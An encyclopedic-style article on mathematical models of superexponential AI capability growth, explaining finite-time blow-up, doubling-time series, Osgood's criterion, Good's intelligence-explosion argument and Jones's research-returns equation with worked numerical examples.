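# Superexponential growth models of AI capability and finite-time blow-up

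## Growth rates, doubling times and curves that reach infinity

Superexponential growth models describe the capability of AI systems as a quantity whose percentage growth rate rises without limit. In many of these models, the quantity passes every finite level before a particular date, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up, or a singularity. The models come from economics and computer science, and most assume that AI systems can do AI research, so better systems may produce still better ones, and faster. The mathematics predates its use for AI. A well-known 1960 forecast used it to predict that world population would become infinite in November 2026.

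### Measuring growth

Every such model needs a measure of AI capability at time t, usually written A(t), but there is no agreement on what it should count. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) combines scores on a family of tasks so that doing better on one task never lowers the total. Economists often use the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. Another candidate is the time horizon from the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the time horizon.

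The slope dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time. Dividing the slope by A gives the growth rate, a percentage per unit of time, which distinguishes the curves below. The doubling time is how long A would take to double at its current growth rate, and it equals about 0.69 divided by that rate. A four-month doubling time means an eightfold gain each year, and a seven-month doubling time means a gain of about 3.3 times.

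The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. The linear one adds 0.1 per period. One exponential grows at a steady 10% per period, compounded continuously, and the other doubles every period. The second-to-last column shows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), whose growth rate also starts at 10%.

| Period | Linear | Exponential at 10% | Exponential, doubling each period | Hyperbola | Hyperbola's growth rate |
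|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 4 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 16 | 1.67 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 64 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 256 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 512 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 955 | 100 | 1,000% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,024 | infinite | none |

For the first four periods the hyperbola looks much like the slow exponential, and slightly noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. The fast exponential is far above both. At period 9 it is still about fifty times higher than the hyperbola, which overtakes it only in the last hundredth of a period before blow-up. So whether a curve blows up has little to do with how large it is or how fast it is growing.

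Whether a growth curve reaches infinity in finite time depends on how long its doublings take. Each doubling of an exponential takes the same amount of time, so infinitely many would take infinitely long. Climbing from A(0) to some level M at growth rate k takes ln(M/A(0))/k, which is finite for every M but grows without bound as M does. Raising k shortens each doubling, but the time to reach infinity is still infinite. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute (computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software on it) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade and by another factor of ten in the eleventh year, but it would remain finite at every later date.

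The hyperbola takes 5 periods to double the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so its infinitely many doublings take 10 periods in total. The doubling times shrink because the growth rate in this example is always a tenth of A, so it rises as A rises. In general, a growth law produces finite-time blow-up exactly when the times needed for all successive gains have a finite sum.

A rising growth rate also makes "doubling time" ambiguous. At the start of the table, the hyperbola's doubling time at its current rate is 6.9 periods, but it actually doubles in 5. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this ambiguity can affect the time to blow-up. In one illustrative model, the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. If that means the doubling time at the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and blow-up comes after 16.65 months.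 If it means the time the first doubling actually takes, blow-up comes after 19.00 months.

People who talk casually about "the singularity" mostly ignore the difference between these curves. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) contrasts 1/(1 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 1, with 2^t, which has none, and points out that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any rapid AI take-off, whether or not the growth curve reaches infinity.

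### When something called exponential does blow up

An exponential with a constant growth rate can't become infinite at a finite date. If a capacity function described as "exponential" reaches infinity at one, either its exponent diverges or its growth law changes before that date.

Any positive quantity, including one that grows hyperbolically, can be written as A(t) = e^(h(t)), so calling a curve exponential because it has this form tells a reader almost nothing. A is finite exactly as long as h is. If h = kt, A is finite at every date, but if h = 1/(t* − t), both h and A go to infinity as t approaches t*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), includes this second curve in its table of growth laws. Fast growth alone does not make A infinite at a finite date. As Ord stresses, the double exponential e^(e^t) eventually overtakes every ordinary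 exponential but is still finite at every date.

The other possibility is that the growth law itself changes. The roboticist Hans Moravec gives an example in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Computer speed V is e^W, where W is the world's stock of knowledge. While humans do the research, W grows at a steady rate and V grows exponentially, roughly as in Moore's law. When computers take over the research, W starts to grow in proportion to V, which turns the exponential into a hyperbola. If speed had been doubling every two years, and the computers initially add knowledge exactly as fast as the humans did, V becomes infinite about 2.9 years after the handover. Before the handover the curve is exponential, so speed data from that period could not, on their own, show that the blow-up was coming.

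The handover in this example is the *onset time*, when growth switches to a law that blows up. The *critical time*, t*, when the curve reaches infinity, comes 2.9 years later. Writers call both times "critical", and comparisons with nuclear physics add to the confusion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first man-made reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as its comparison. A pile goes critical when k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, passes one. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count then doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. Going critical marked the start of ordinary exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any finite time.

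*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "critical" in much the same way, for the state in which a gain in capability begins to amplify itself. In its model, a system can enter that state, improve rapidly for a while, and leave it as the remaining improvements get harder. Jafari and colleagues use "critical threshold" for a level of capability rather than a date. At that level, A is finite, but its slope may become infinite.

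So a take-off can begin without leading to a critical time. The table shows the reverse case, a critical time with no onset, because one law holds from the first period. Forecasting the onset is also a different problem from forecasting the critical time. Li and colleagues work out the distribution of the blow-up time in their model, but list detecting an unknown onset as an open problem.

### Good's argument and its missing step

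The case for expecting a rising growth rate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

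In ordinary research, findings accumulate but the researchers stay about as able as they were. If AI systems do the research and their findings improve AI systems, each finding also improves the researchers who make the next one, so progress might speed up.

Feedback alone doesn't make a growth rate rise. Interest in a savings account earns more interest, yet the balance grows at a constant percentage rate. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this point using Bostrom's own concepts of the effort a system puts into improving itself and its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises because the system finds the easy discoveries first, growth is slower than exponential.

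Good's article has no step that rules this out. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument premise by premise. He identifies its most crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that this could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if greater intelligence doesn't improve design. Returns could also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, each generation would still be smarter than the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

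Even if the thesis is true, it implies less than people tend to assume. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, indefinitely, and each takes a year to build, capability grows at a constant 10% a year, like the savings account. The growth rate rises only if the percentage gains get bigger or the generations take less time to build.

Shorter rounds are the basis of what Chalmers calls the speed explosion, an argument the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (Moravec's equations, with the same two-year doubling, reach infinity in 2.9 years because the designers speed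 up continuously rather than after each doubling.) This version does specify how one round speeds up the next, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which a sceptic who expects diminishing returns would deny.

Yudkowsky calls the open question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Pessimists point out that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each fixed step in performance. If AI research is similar, reinvested gains would soon dwindle. Others note that the world economy has grown only roughly exponentially, although people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades. Proponents of an explosion reply that humans never got to reinvest in faster neurons or better brains, as an AI could, and that human evolution doesn't seem to have needed ever-greater selection for each advance in intelligence. All of this evidence comes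 from other domains, so it doesn't measure the returns on AI research itself.

Tadepalli states the condition in terms closer to what can be measured. Research gets harder, so each round of progress takes more effort than the last. If doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the capacity to do research, each round adds more capacity than the next one needs, and progress accelerates. If capacity less than doubles, growth slows. Tadepalli also requires that the acceleration sustain itself, since a temporary rise in the growth rate would look the same for a while.

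Evidence that AI is helping with AI research doesn't settle this either way. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but note that this isn't an estimate of returns. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of the field, cautions that even demonstrated gains in the ability to improve AI over a few generations needn't imply sustained acceleration. Good wrote "unquestionably" at this step of the argument more than sixty years ago, but it still needs evidence.

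### How modellers read the infinity

People who write down equations with a critical time don't generally expect anything to become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes it, and says the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some point before t*. Li and colleagues report the same attitude in the working paper whose equation they start from, which treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the place where the model breaks down. Chalmers notes that known physics, or merely a finite supply of energy, would prevent endless improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before the singularity. (There are odd exceptions, since a few measures could reach infinity quite harmlessly; the average time between a system's errors does so if the errors simply stop.)

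A model that must eventually fail can still be useful before it does. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs short, and Ord argues similarly that a hyperbola might hold for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. The hyperbola in the table reaches 1,000 at period 9.99. If some ceiling near that height stops the growth, A never becomes infinite, but t* is still a very good estimate of when A reaches the ceiling. If the law stops holding at period 5, when A is only 2, t* doesn't correspond to any event.

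We can't tell from the equation which of these cases applies. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) argues for such models but concedes that studying growth dynamics alone can't show whether real AI would ever reach the abrupt transition they describe.

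## Which growth laws blow up, and when

A growth law gives the slope of A in terms of A itself. The simplest laws with a critical time use a power of A:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The constant c sets the speed, and the excess exponent ε sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cA^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is always c and growth is exponential. If ε is 0.39, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has ε = 1, so every doubling of A doubles its growth rate.

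### The critical time of a power law

To solve the equation, move everything that involves A to one side:

A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt

Then integrate the left side from the starting level A0 up to A, and the right side from 0 to t:

(A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/ε = ct

Solving for A gives

A(t) = A0 (1 − εcA0^ε t)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily from 1 to 0, and A goes to infinity as the bracket reaches 0. That happens at

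t* = 1/(εcA0^ε)

If ε is negative, the bracket grows instead, and A rises forever as an ordinary power of time.

The growth rate at the start is g = cA0^ε, so the critical time is 1/(εg) and depends only on ε and g. Any later moment can also serve as the start, so the time left is always 1/ε divided by the current growth rate. When nine tenths of the time to blow-up has passed, the growth rate is therefore ten times its initial value.

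*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates for fully automated AI research that imply ε = 0.39. Li and colleagues borrow this value, purely as an illustration, and combine it with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. That doubling time means an initial growth rate of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month, so t* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. The table shows when A reaches various multiples of its starting level, alongside the times for an exponential with the same initial growth rate.

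| Gain in A | Power law, ε = 0.39 (months) | Exponential (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.94 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 9.87 | 14.9 |
| 100 times | 13.88 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 times | 15.52 | 44.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 16.57 | 89.7 |
| infinite | 16.65 | never |

The two curves are about two weeks apart at the first doubling and more than six years apart at a millionfold gain.

The first row also shows why this date is earlier than the 19.00 months obtained when the first doubling itself lasts 4.5 months. The growth rate rises from 0.154 to 0.202 per month while A doubles, so the first doubling takes 3.94 months. For it to last 4.5 months, the initial rate must be 0.135 per month. Every interval on the curve is inversely proportional to the initial rate, so the critical time increases by the same factor, 4.5/3.94.

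A doubling time of 4.5 months can be read a third way, as the time in which the initial slope, continued as a straight line, would add A0. The initial growth rate is then 1/4.5, or 22% per month, and Li and colleagues calculate a blow-up after 11.54 months. If the 4.5 months comes from a past period of steady exponential growth, 16.65 months seems the natural answer, because such data measure the growth rate at the moment the feedback begins. A reader can't tell which of the three readings a critical time is based on unless the source defines doubling time.

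### Doublings that shrink by a constant factor

The same law can also be described by its doubling times. Integrating from A to 2A shows that this doubling takes (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εcA^ε). Starting from 2A instead of A divides that time by 2^ε, so each doubling takes q = 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, whatever the level of A.

For ε = 0.39, q is about 0.763. If the first doubling takes d0 = 4.5 months, the next ones take 3.43, 2.62, 2.00 and 1.53 months, and so on. Call the total S, so that S = d0 + d0q + d0q² + … Multiplying by q removes the first term, which means S − qS = d0, and therefore

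S = d0/(1 − q)

With these numbers, S is 4.5/0.237, or 19.00 months. This is the critical time if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months. Solomonoff's series of two years, one year, six months and so on is the case ε = 1, where q = 1/2.

Chan and colleagues report that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if returns to research stayed at the estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared. According to Li and colleagues, that figure is the sum of the first nine terms of this series, 17.3 months. After nine doublings, A has grown 512-fold and the growth rate is about 11 times its initial value. The year and a half is therefore the time to a finite speed-up, and a ceiling on A far above 512 times its initial value would not change it. If the law still held, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take another 1.7 months.

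As ε shrinks, q approaches 1 and the blow-up comes later, but it still happens at a finite time for any ε > 0. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n+1)/n, so ε = 1/n. With A0 = 1 and c = 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which blows up at t = n. As n goes to infinity, this solution approaches e^t, by the classic limit definition of the exponential, and the blow-up time goes to infinity. Moravec says he was surprised that just setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity.

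In practice, a small ε is hard to notice. With ε = 0.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the critical time is 54 years away, and after ten doublings the doubling time has fallen by less than 7%. With ε = 0.02, the critical time is 27 years away.

### The blow-up condition

Power laws are convenient, but nobody has shown that AI research follows one. The method for finding t* works for any law of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Near the level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these small times from A0 to infinity gives the whole wait:

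t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If capability A starts at A0 > 0 and grows as dA/dt = f(A), with f positive, it becomes infinite in finite time exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 to infinity is finite. The value of the integral is the time until blow-up. For f(A) = cA^(1+ε), with c and ε positive, that time is 1/(εcA0^ε).

*An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits the test to the mathematician W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, gives a modern statement, which requires that f not change too abruptly and that it be positive at every level from A0 upwards. Positivity matters because a curve cannot climb past a level where its slope is zero. If f(A) is A²(1 − A/1,000), A at first grows almost exactly like the hyperbola, then levels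 off below 1,000.

Ord stresses that the test depends on all levels of A together. With dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, growth blows up after exactly 1 period. If some obstacle holds the slope at 5 while A climbs from 10 to 20, that climb takes 2 periods instead of 0.05, so the critical time moves from 1 to 2.95, but the blow-up still happens. If the slope instead follows A² up to A = 1,000 and equals 1,000A from there on, the curve is the same for the first 0.999 periods, during which A grows a thousandfold, but it then becomes a very fast exponential and never reaches infinity.

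AI developers can measure returns only at levels that AI has already reached, but the integral depends on the levels above. As Ord notes, such measurements are evidence, but without strong assumptions about the form of f they can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

Randomness doesn't change the test much. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random times, and in the simplest version each one multiplies A by the same factor. Blow-up then happens with probability one if the expected waits between improvements have a finite sum, and with probability zero otherwise. This is the same test as the integral if the arrival rate only rises or only falls as A grows. A minimum time for every round of improvement matters far more, because it prevents blow-up under all of these laws.

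### What the 2025 framework proves

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* applies integrals of this kind to growth that doesn't follow an exact law. Jafari and colleagues prove one theorem for growth that stays above a known curve and another for growth that stays below one.

The blow-up theorem assumes that, from some level of capability upwards, the slope is always at least aA^p, with a positive and p greater than 1. If A starts at or above that level, it must reach infinity, and it must do so no later than

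A0^(1−p)/(a(p − 1))

With p = 1 + ε and a = c, this bound becomes 1/(εcA0^ε), the critical time of the pure power law. The proof compares the power law with a curve that starts at the same height and always climbs at least as fast, and so can't blow up later. With the numbers used above, AI progress could speed up or slow down in any pattern and would still blow up within 16.65 months, as long as its slope never fell below the power law's.

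The no-blow-up theorem assumes that the growth rate dA/dt is at most a(t)φ(A), where a(t) is positive and bounded over any finite period, φ never decreases, and ∫ dA/φ(A) diverges as A goes to infinity. Dividing by φ(A) and integrating over time shows that ∫ dA/φ(A), taken from the starting value of A to its current value, is at most the integral of a(t) to date. That bound is finite at every date, but ∫ dA/φ(A) would have to be infinite for A to reach infinity, so A stays finite. In the simplest case, the growth rate is at most a bounded multiple of A.

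Because this result allows the multiplier a(t) to change over time, it covers cases where a(t) is computing power that comes from outside the loop and grows exponentially. If the slope is e^t A, the solution is a double exponential, A0 e^(e^t − 1), which soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Outside resources that grow exponentially therefore can't produce a blow-up by themselves. A blow-up requires the slope to rise more than proportionally with A.

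Both theorems have conditions that are hard to establish for a real process. The blow-up theorem requires a lower bound that holds at every level up to infinity, which no real process could be expected to satisfy. The no-blow-up theorem requires an upper bound that holds even at levels nobody has observed, but it is more useful because a physical limit, such as a cap on electrical power, might supply that bound in advance.

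Papers differ on what "Osgood condition" means. Jafari and colleagues use it for an infinite integral, which rules out blow-up, while Li and colleagues use it for a finite integral, which guarantees blow-up.

Jafari and colleagues also count an infinite slope at their critical threshold as a singularity. Ichida gives the simple equation dA/dt = 1/(1 − A) as an example of this behaviour, which mathematicians call quenching. If A starts at zero, then A = 1 − √(1 − 2t), so the slope becomes infinite at t = 0.5, while A itself is finite, at 1.

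### Superexponential growth that never blows up

In a narrow range of laws between exponentials and power laws, the growth rate rises without limit but the curve never reaches infinity. In Ord's example, a capability measure A grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. A then grows as e^(0.05t²), which overtakes every exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, is finite at every date. Its growth rate is proportional to the square root of ln A.

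A better-known case is

dA/dt = kA ln A

Let u stand for ln A. The slope of u is the growth rate of A, which here is ku, so u itself grows exponentially. That makes A a double exponential:

A(t) = A0^(e^(kt))

Growth under dA/dt = kA ln A never blows up in finite time, even though its doubling times shrink towards zero. The doubling that takes A from 2^n to 2^(n+1) lasts ln((n+1)/n)/k, which is roughly 1/(kn). Successive doubling times therefore shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite. Under a power law with an exponent above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the total is finite. The blow-up condition also shows that kA ln A growth has no finite-time blow-up, because the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which grows without limit. It grows extremely slowly, reaching only 5.4 when A is 10^100.

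Changing the units of A in a power law only changes the constant c. In a law with a logarithm, such as kA ln A, the units determine where ln A is zero, and a system that starts exactly at A = 1 never grows. Moravec avoids this by using 1 + ln A as the factor, so that growth from A = 1 starts at a normal rate. Both versions require the modeler to choose a reference level for A, and that choice affects the forecast.

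According to Ord, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought growth proportional to A ln A more plausible than growth proportional to a power of A above 1, because it avoids the vertical asymptote. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil said he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. He also believed that double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

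Ord also independently reached an argument for the form of the law. Let A be the number of AI systems doing research, and suppose that each contributes in proportion to ln A, perhaps because it benefits a little from the others' findings. Their total contribution is then proportional to A ln A. Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, or for researchers to duplicate each other's work, could easily push growth out of the range.

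Kurzweil's appeal to a finite world is weaker than it appears. With k = 0.1 per month and A0 = e, the double exponential passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 52 months, so a finite world would stop this curve as well. The double exponential does have a value at every date, which is mathematically convenient but is little evidence about which curve AI would follow before it met a limit.

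The range also has no sharp upper edge. Multiplying the slope by another factor, ln(ln A), gives a triple exponential, and one more nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, all without blow-up. But raising the last factor in any of these laws to a power even slightly above 1 produces a critical time again. A modeller who is unsure about a factor that grows as slowly as ln(ln A) therefore cannot be sure whether the model has a critical time.

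### An exponent that reaches infinity

Squaring the logarithm is enough to cross that boundary:

dA/dt = kA(ln A)²

With u = ln A as before, the slope of u is now ku², so u is a hyperbola, and A is an exponential whose exponent blows up:

A(t) = exp(1/(k(t* − t))), where t* = 1/(k ln A0)

If A0 = e and k = 0.1 per month, the critical time is 10 months, and the exponent is 10/(10 − t). The table compares this law with three others with the same starting level and initial growth rate, 10% per month. Two of the four blow up, both at month 10.

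| Month | Exponential, kA | kA ln A | Hyperbola, (k/e)A² | kA(ln A)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 7.39 |
| 9 | 6.69 | 11.7 | 27.2 | 22,026 |
| 9.9 | 7.32 | 14.7 | 272 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 10 | 7.39 | 15.2 | infinite | infinite |

The four growth laws give values within a factor of two of each other at month 5, but by month 9 squaring the logarithm changes the value by a factor of nearly 2,000.

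The hyperbola and the squared-logarithm law share a critical time but approach it very differently. Ord describes curves of the squared-logarithm kind as faster than any hyperbola but less explosive, because less of the growth happens in the final moment. The hyperbola in the table reaches one million about 70 seconds before blow-up, while the squared-logarithm curve reaches it 22 days before. The critical time is therefore an almost perfect estimate of when A passes one million on the hyperbola, but it is three weeks late for the other curve.

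Moravec found two relatives of this law. The slope A(1 + ln A)², starting from A = 1, gives exp(t/(1 − t)), which is the same curve in different units. Squaring only the logarithm gives the slope A(1 + (ln A)²), whose solution, exp(tan t), blows up at t = π/2. These examples mainly help locate the boundary. The argument about researchers and spillovers would produce the squared law only if each researcher's contribution rose with the square of the logarithm, and nobody quoted here gives a reason why it would.

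### Exponential growth that switches to a law with blow-up

An exponential with a constant rate can also lead to a critical time if the law changes along the way. Suppose that A grows at the constant rate k until the onset time s, when it has reached the level A_s. From then on, the slope is

dA/dt = kA(A/A_s)^ε

The factor in brackets equals 1 at the moment of the switch, so the growth rate doesn't jump. It simply stops being constant. The formula for a power law now applies with k as the initial rate, which gives

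t* = s + 1/(εk)

With a doubling time of 4.5 months, ε = 0.39 and an onset at month 18, A first grows exponentially by a factor of 16, then blows up 16.65 months after the onset, at month 34.65. The time from onset to blow-up doesn't depend on A_s, the level of A at the onset, so delaying the onset by a year delays the blow-up by exactly a year, even though A is then more than six times higher when the feedback begins. The handover in Moravec's 1999 model is the case ε = 1. With a two-year doubling time, the formula gives 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years, the same as in his model.

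These results assume that the growth rate stays continuous when AI systems take over research. Suppose instead that the systems could already match the human pace of research at month 0, but their developer kept them out of research until month 18. By then they are 16 times more capable, so the growth rate jumps by a factor of 16^0.39, or nearly three, when they take over. Blow-up follows 5.6 months later, at month 23.65, compared with month 16.65 if they had taken over at month 0. The 18-month wait therefore delays blow-up by 7 months, whereas a smooth switch would suggest a delay of 18.

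The switch needn't be sudden, either. If humans and AI systems contribute side by side, the slope might be the sum of an exponential part and a power-law part:

dA/dt = kA + cA^(1+ε)

This equation has no onset time, since one law holds from the beginning, and A blows up however small c is. Substituting A^(−ε) for A makes it easy to solve, and the critical time is

t* = ln(1 + k/(cA0^ε))/(εk)

Let k and ε be as before, and let the AI part start at 1% of the human part. After 40 months the growth rate is only about 12% above what humans alone would achieve. The two parts are equal around month 65, and A reaches infinity in month 77. The equation stays the same throughout, though someone looking at a graph of this curve would probably see an onset in the fifth or sixth year. Dividing c by ten would delay the blow-up by about three years, because the critical time depends on the logarithm of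 the starting share.

### Growth laws in order

The table below, adapted from Ord, lists growth laws in order of increasing slope, omitting constants. The third column shows how the length of the nth doubling changes as n grows, and blow-up occurs if and only if those lengths have a finite sum. The final row is unusual because A rises only as the logarithm of a hyperbola, so its curve lags behind every hyperbola with the same critical time until the last instant.

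| Slope dA/dt | A(t) grows like | Length of the nth doubling | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | t | grows like 2^n | no |
| √A | t² | grows like 2^(n/2) | no |
| A | e^t | constant | no |
| A√(ln A) | e^(t²) | shrinks like 1/√n | no |
| A ln A | e^(e^t) | shrinks like 1/n | no |
| A ln A ln(ln A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | shrinks like 1/(n ln n) | no |
| A(ln A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | shrinks like 1/n² | yes |
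| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | shrinks like 0.9993^n | yes |
| A^1.39 | 1/(t* − t)^2.56 | shrinks like 0.763^n | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | shrinks like 0.5^n | yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | shrinks like 0.25^n | yes |
| e^A | −ln(t* − t) | shrinks like e^(−2^n) | yes |

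## The returns parameter in models of automated AI research

Whether a power law blows up depends on ε, so modellers need to estimate ε. Most of the recent attempts borrow from the economics of innovation, where the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers and how hard new ideas are to find. If AI systems do the research, improving their software also increases the number of researchers.

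### Jones's equation

Many current models start from an equation for the growth of technology that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord and Tadepalli, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Jones's λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

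Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). Every doubling of A therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β, unless L grows. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 1, technology improves only linearly. Yet technology has historically grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to a population that was itself growing exponentially. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

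growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Now suppose that AI systems can do all of AI research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computing hardware, or compute. With a stock of compute C, the research workforce is L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is a power law with ε = λ − β, and it blows up if λ is greater than β. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, but progress now enlarges the workforce looking for them. Strictly, the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour of fixed ability, so Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion".

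The value ε = 0.39 comes from this equation. Li and colleagues report Chan and colleagues' central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The net effect is a 31% rise in the growth rate per doubling, which corresponds to ε = 0.39.

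A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it is above Jones's maximum. It implies that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Data from a period of steady growth can't confirm that value, because only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from them. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and ε would be 0.28. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, blow-up would then come after 23.3 months instead of 16.65.

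### What r stands for

The ratio λ/β is usually called the returns to research effort, or r. In steady growth, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r = 1.4, doubling cumulative effort makes software 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates. If r = 0.8, the same chips can run only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows down.

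Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, so they are easy to confuse. If r is the ratio λ/β, the exponent equals 1 + β(r − 1). With Chan and colleagues' values, the two are almost identical, 1.386 and 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If β were 0.5, a ratio of 1.4 would give an exponent of 1.2, and mistaking the ratio for the exponent would halve the predicted time to blow-up.

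### A model without diminishing returns

The 2020 paper *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* has the same feedback loop but no β. In its model, AI's growth rate is proportional to the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. While people do it, that intelligence is constant and AI improves exponentially. Once AI is as intelligent as people, it takes over the engineering, and growth follows dA/dt = kA². In Jones's terms, λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite.

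The paper's illustration measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that humans start 100 times as intelligent as AI. AI catches up after about 10 years and becomes infinite 2.16 years later. If ε were 0.39 instead of 1, the time from catching up to becoming infinite would be about five and a half years. If β were greater than λ, blow-up would never happen.

The 2020 paper also considers a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, which leads to the kA ln A law. AI's growth so far can't show which relation is right, because each candidate reproduces the current growth rate for some value of k. Jones's equation has the advantage that economists can compare its ratio λ/β with historical data, at least roughly.

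### The argument in four premises

To get from Jones's equation to a blow-up driven by software alone, one has to accept four premises:

1. AI systems can do all of the research.
2. λ is greater than β, so r is greater than 1.
3. A shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold the research back.
4. r stays above 1 long enough to matter.

### How much of the research AI can do

The evidence for the first premise has changed quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report that, as of September 2026, its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take staff days. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI cautioned that month that human steering was still important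 and that increased compute made the effect of its agents harder to isolate.

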